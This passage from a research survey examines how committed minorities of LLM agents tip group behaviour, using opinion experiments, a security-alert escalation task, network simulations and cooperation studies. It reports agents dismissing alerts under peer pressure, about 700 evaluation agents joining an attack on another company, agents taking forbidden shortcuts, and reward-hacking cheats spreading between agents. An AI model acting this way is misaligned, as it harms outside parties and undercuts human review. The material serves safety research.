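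These results come from an unusually bare setting, in which agents had no information except the list of opinions and the researchers switched off or minimised reasoning in the two commercial models. Rewording the prompt kept the shape of the curve but shifted β and *h* enough to move some pairs across the boundary. "Misaligned" in the title means that a group holds the opinion it would not have reached from an even start, which need not be dangerous.

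### How many committed agents it takes

Committed agents change the majority that the others see. If there are *z* of them for every ordinary agent, all supporting the first opinion, the visible majority is (*m* + *z*)/(1 + *z*) instead of *m*. The tipping point is the value of *z* at which the stuck state disappears. The table gives this value for β = 2 when all the ordinary agents start with the other opinion.

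| Leaning of the ordinary agents | Committed agents per 50 ordinary ones | Share of the combined group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 towards the committed agents' choice | 2.0 | 4% |
| 0.1 towards it | 5.5 | 10% |
| None | 9.5 | 16% |
| 0.1 against it | 14.2 | 22% |
| 0.2 against it | 19.9 | 28% |

The minority needed to push a population in the direction it already leans can thus be a small fraction of the size needed to push it the other way. In every row, the population stays flipped after the committed agents leave, because the leaning is below the limit of 0.27. If the leaning against the committed agents' choice is above 0.5, there is no tipping point at this value of β, and support for that choice grows only gradually as more committed agents arrive.

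In the main demonstration by De Marzo and colleagues, 35 committed agents changed the opinion of 50 others, which kept the new opinion after the 35 were removed. Those 35 were a large minority, at 41% of the combined group. Fewer would also have worked, since the same change of opinion occurred in another experiment that used at most 30 committed agents. The researchers report that fewer than 10% were enough in some cases. With a different pair of opinions, about renewable energy, the 50 others returned to their original view once the committed agents were removed, even when there had been 225 of them.

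A minority can also look larger than it is. An agent responds to the opinions it sees, so a few agents that post constantly may influence it as much as a large group that rarely posts.

### A population that recovers

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) found no lasting flip in a task closer to real work. Twelve agents, all running Llama 3.1 8B, had to escalate a security alert for human review or dismiss it. They met in pairs, remembered their last five meetings and earned points for matching their partner's choice. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced some of them with agents that always dismissed the alert.

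Before these replacements, the researchers measured how likely an agent was to dismiss the alert after seeing zero to five dismissals by its partners. They used these measurements to forecast how often the remaining honest agents would dismiss the alert under pressure. The first and last rows of the table come from a separate set of runs.

| Committed agents out of 12 | Forecast dismissals | Measured dismissals |
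|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 53% |
| 2 | 60% | 61% |
| 4 | 65% | 66% |
| 5 | 68% | 68% |
| 6 | 72% | 69% |

Dismissals rose smoothly, with no sudden jump even when half of the group was committed. After the committed agents were gone, the average returned to near its original level, whether the pressure had lasted five rounds or 30. Individual groups were less steady. In all four runs where the researchers removed the committed agents without replacing them, the remaining agents later again had a period when at least 75% dismissed the alert. Only six agents remained in those runs, so five dismissing it was enough to pass 75%.

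The steepness of the response explains most of the disagreement between the two studies. In both models, a second stable state can exist only if the slope of the response exceeds 1 somewhere. Magistrali and Shani calculated that the slope in their population could be at most 0.904 (95% interval 0.783 to 1.021), so their data do not rule out a limit above 1. But such a limit would only make a second stable state possible, and the slope stayed below about 0.61 over the range of dismissal rates that their fitted curve can produce.

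Magistrali and Shani's model and settings also favoured a gentle response. Their model, Llama 3.1 8B, was one of those that followed the majority least in the study by De Marzo and colleagues, where it recovered on the pair of opinions that trapped Gemma. Magistrali and Shani ran their agents at a *temperature* of 0.7, while the opinion experiments used 0.2. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. When Magistrali and Shani recalculated the limit from the same data for lower temperatures, it rose to 1.03 at 0.5 and 1.19 at 0.2, but they did not run a population at those temperatures. They also could not test whether models with a steeper response get stuck on alerts, because the Qwen, Gemma and Phi models they tried hardly varied their answers.

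In the alert task, how an agent judged alerts on its own was also a poor guide to how the group judged them. Alone, an agent dismissed two similar borderline alerts 39% and 34% of the time, and even that small gap depended on which option the prompt listed first. Among 12 honest agents, the figures were about 26% and 54%.

Second, the agents mostly followed a clear rule despite pressure to break it. In one version, the instructions said that an alert must stay open if a required record was missing. When six committed agents dismissed such an alert, the other six did so only 1.1% of the time, about the same as without pressure. The figure rose to 4.9% when the committed agents also gave persuasive reasons. The main results came from alerts where dismissal was defensible, so they show how agents conform in doubtful cases, not how easily conformity overrides an explicit safety rule.

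Letting honest agents see each other's reasons was a less reliable defence. In one experiment, it reduced the effect of the committed agents but also made the group dismiss more alerts when no committed agents were present. The group then reached the 75% level sooner than a group that saw random words instead of reasons.

### Who is connected to whom

In most of these experiments, every agent could meet or see every other, but real agents often work through a coordinator or with a few regular partners. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 10,000 agents using an earlier study's records of how four models respond to each possible memory in the naming game. The table gives the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention, by their position in the network.

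| Position of the committed agents | Very uneven network | Nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 3% | 6% |
| Random | 16% | 13% |
| Least-connected agents | 35% | 15% |

On the very uneven network, the best-connected agents had about 55 partners each and the least connected had about four, so a committed agent at the centre took part in roughly 13 times as many interactions as one at the edge. If cautious behaviour spreads the way names do, a cautious agent that hands out work to dozens of others could have more influence than several cautious agents at the edges. A reckless agent in that position could do correspondingly more damage.

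Networks were also usually easier to tip than populations in which everyone could meet. With Microsoft's Phi-4, overturning the stronger convention took 29% committed agents in a fully mixed population but 13% when each agent had four partners. One likely reason is that, in a network, some agents have several committed partners by chance. If 13% of agents are committed and each agent has four random partners, about 8% of agents have at least two committed partners and meet the new convention in at least half of their interactions. Llama 3.1 70B was an exception. Overturning its stronger convention took 24% in a fully mixed population and 31% with four partners.

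Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using factual claims instead of names. Dhayalkar used 73,080 exchanges with eight small open models to measure how an agent changes its confidence in a claim after hearing a peer's view, and then simulated populations of 10,000 agents. The network's connectivity explained essentially none of the variation in the final average belief. Each model's own drift mattered much more, and it led populations of four of the eight models to believe false claims.

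The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. In the naming game, neither answer is correct and agents have to match someone, so their choices depend largely on their partners. When the question is whether a claim about the world is true, a model already tends to believe one answer, and that tendency can outweigh its partners' influence. Passaro and colleagues also found their largest effect from where the committed agents sat in the network, whereas Dhayalkar varied how densely the whole network was connected. Choosing between a cautious and a reckless action probably partly resembles both situations, because a model has its own leaning but may also look to others when the right action is unclear.

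### When many agents misbehave at once

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation joined an attack on another company, many of them within a day. Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, argues that a shared public signal can produce such a wave even if no agent responds to how many others have joined. The pattern would look the same as conformity, in which each agent that joins makes others more likely to join.

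Suppose that 1,000 agents are considering a forbidden shortcut, and their confidence that it will help them is spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If the shortcut is worth trying only for agents that are at least 90% sure, 100 of them take it. Then a message that everyone can read makes the shortcut easier, so that being 20% sure is enough. The number of agents taking it jumps almost at once from 100 to 800, even though each agent would have made the same choice if it alone had read the message.

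Sociologists have long used Mark Granovetter's threshold model, in which people join once enough others have. This model can also produce sudden jumps, but *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter’s threshold model for social tipping* shows that the outcome may instead change smoothly, depending on the mix of people who always act and people who might. The shape of a participation curve therefore can't identify the cause.

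In Graber's basic model, each additional participant gives the other agents a reason to wait, because it becomes more likely that someone will soon find a solution that everyone can use. The version that best fits the July record includes no influence among the agents that responded. It combines agents of differing beliefs with a series of public discoveries. But a few coordinating agents made those discoveries, and the model does not explain their behaviour. Graber also notes that the published data do not show whether agents that received assignments from the coordinators joined sooner, which would be evidence of direct influence.

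The earlier experiments on reward hacking show that one agent's cheating can lead others to cheat. More agents followed when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, so they were partly learning that cheating works, not just imitating. An operator who removes the first offenders may therefore stop the imitation, but this will do little about a public message that every other agent has already read.

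### Can a cautious minority tip a population towards safety?

The response curve treats both options alike, so committed agents could in principle flip a population from reckless to cautious or the reverse. Flipping a reckless population would take the smaller numbers of committed agents at the top of the tipping-point table if the ordinary agents lean towards caution but are stuck on the reckless option, and the larger numbers if they lean towards recklessness.

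No published experiment appears to test directly for tipping points in a mix of committed agents, which accept a loss to avoid harm, and ordinary agents, which may or may not follow them. The closest tests concern cooperation. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), language-model agents decided how much to invest in a common resource, and their contributions normally declined from about 55% over ten rounds. The decline practically stopped when cooperative "anchoring agents" made up 10% of the group, and contributions rose slightly when they made up 20%. The small minority had a real effect, but it was gradual, with no sign of a sudden flip between 10% and 20%.

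Other evidence that a cooperative minority can influence a group is more limited. *SODE* (2026) compared groups in which 40% of agents were steadfast cooperators with groups that had none. Reasoning models wrote somewhat more about mutual benefit when grouped with the cooperators, though an agent's wording is weaker evidence than its choices. In the earlier public goods games, four Claude agents got a habitual free-rider to contribute nearly everything, but the cooperators were the majority in that group. *You Only Align Once* (2026) trains "seed agents" to win others over to cooperative strategies in group discussion, and reports that this ability carries over to new settings without further training.

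In the clearest negative result, Dhayalkar fixed up to 10% of the simulated agents at 95% confidence in the true answer, but they moved the average belief by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fixed agents mainly prevented agreement. With one model, the share of populations that reached a consensus fell from 91% to 17%. This could still improve safety, because a group that can't agree on a reckless plan may do less harm, provided that it doesn't act until it agrees.

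The alert task could provide a direct test if the committed agents always escalated instead of always dismissing. If honest agents responded to escalations as steeply as they did to dismissals near their normal level, where the slope was 0.47, two committed escalators among 12 agents would cut the others' dismissals from about 54% to 46%, and six would cut them to about 36%. With a response this gradual, the benefit would last only as long as the cautious agents stayed. A steeper response would let a temporary group of cautious agents make a lasting difference, but a temporary group of reckless agents could undo it in the same way.

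Reckless agents may also be committed. *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks* (Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues, 2012) models two committed groups that push in opposite directions. Once one group exceeds a critical share of the population, enlarging the other brings only gradual gains, with no sudden flip. If committed reckless agents exceeded that share, a cautious minority would have no tipping point to reach until the number of committed reckless agents fell.

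Caution also has practical drawbacks that names and opinions lack. An agent that escalates every doubtful alert uses up reviewers' time, and a developer that rewards speed may train the habit away. A population could become cautious through conformity and still drift back if it remained below the adoption threshold.
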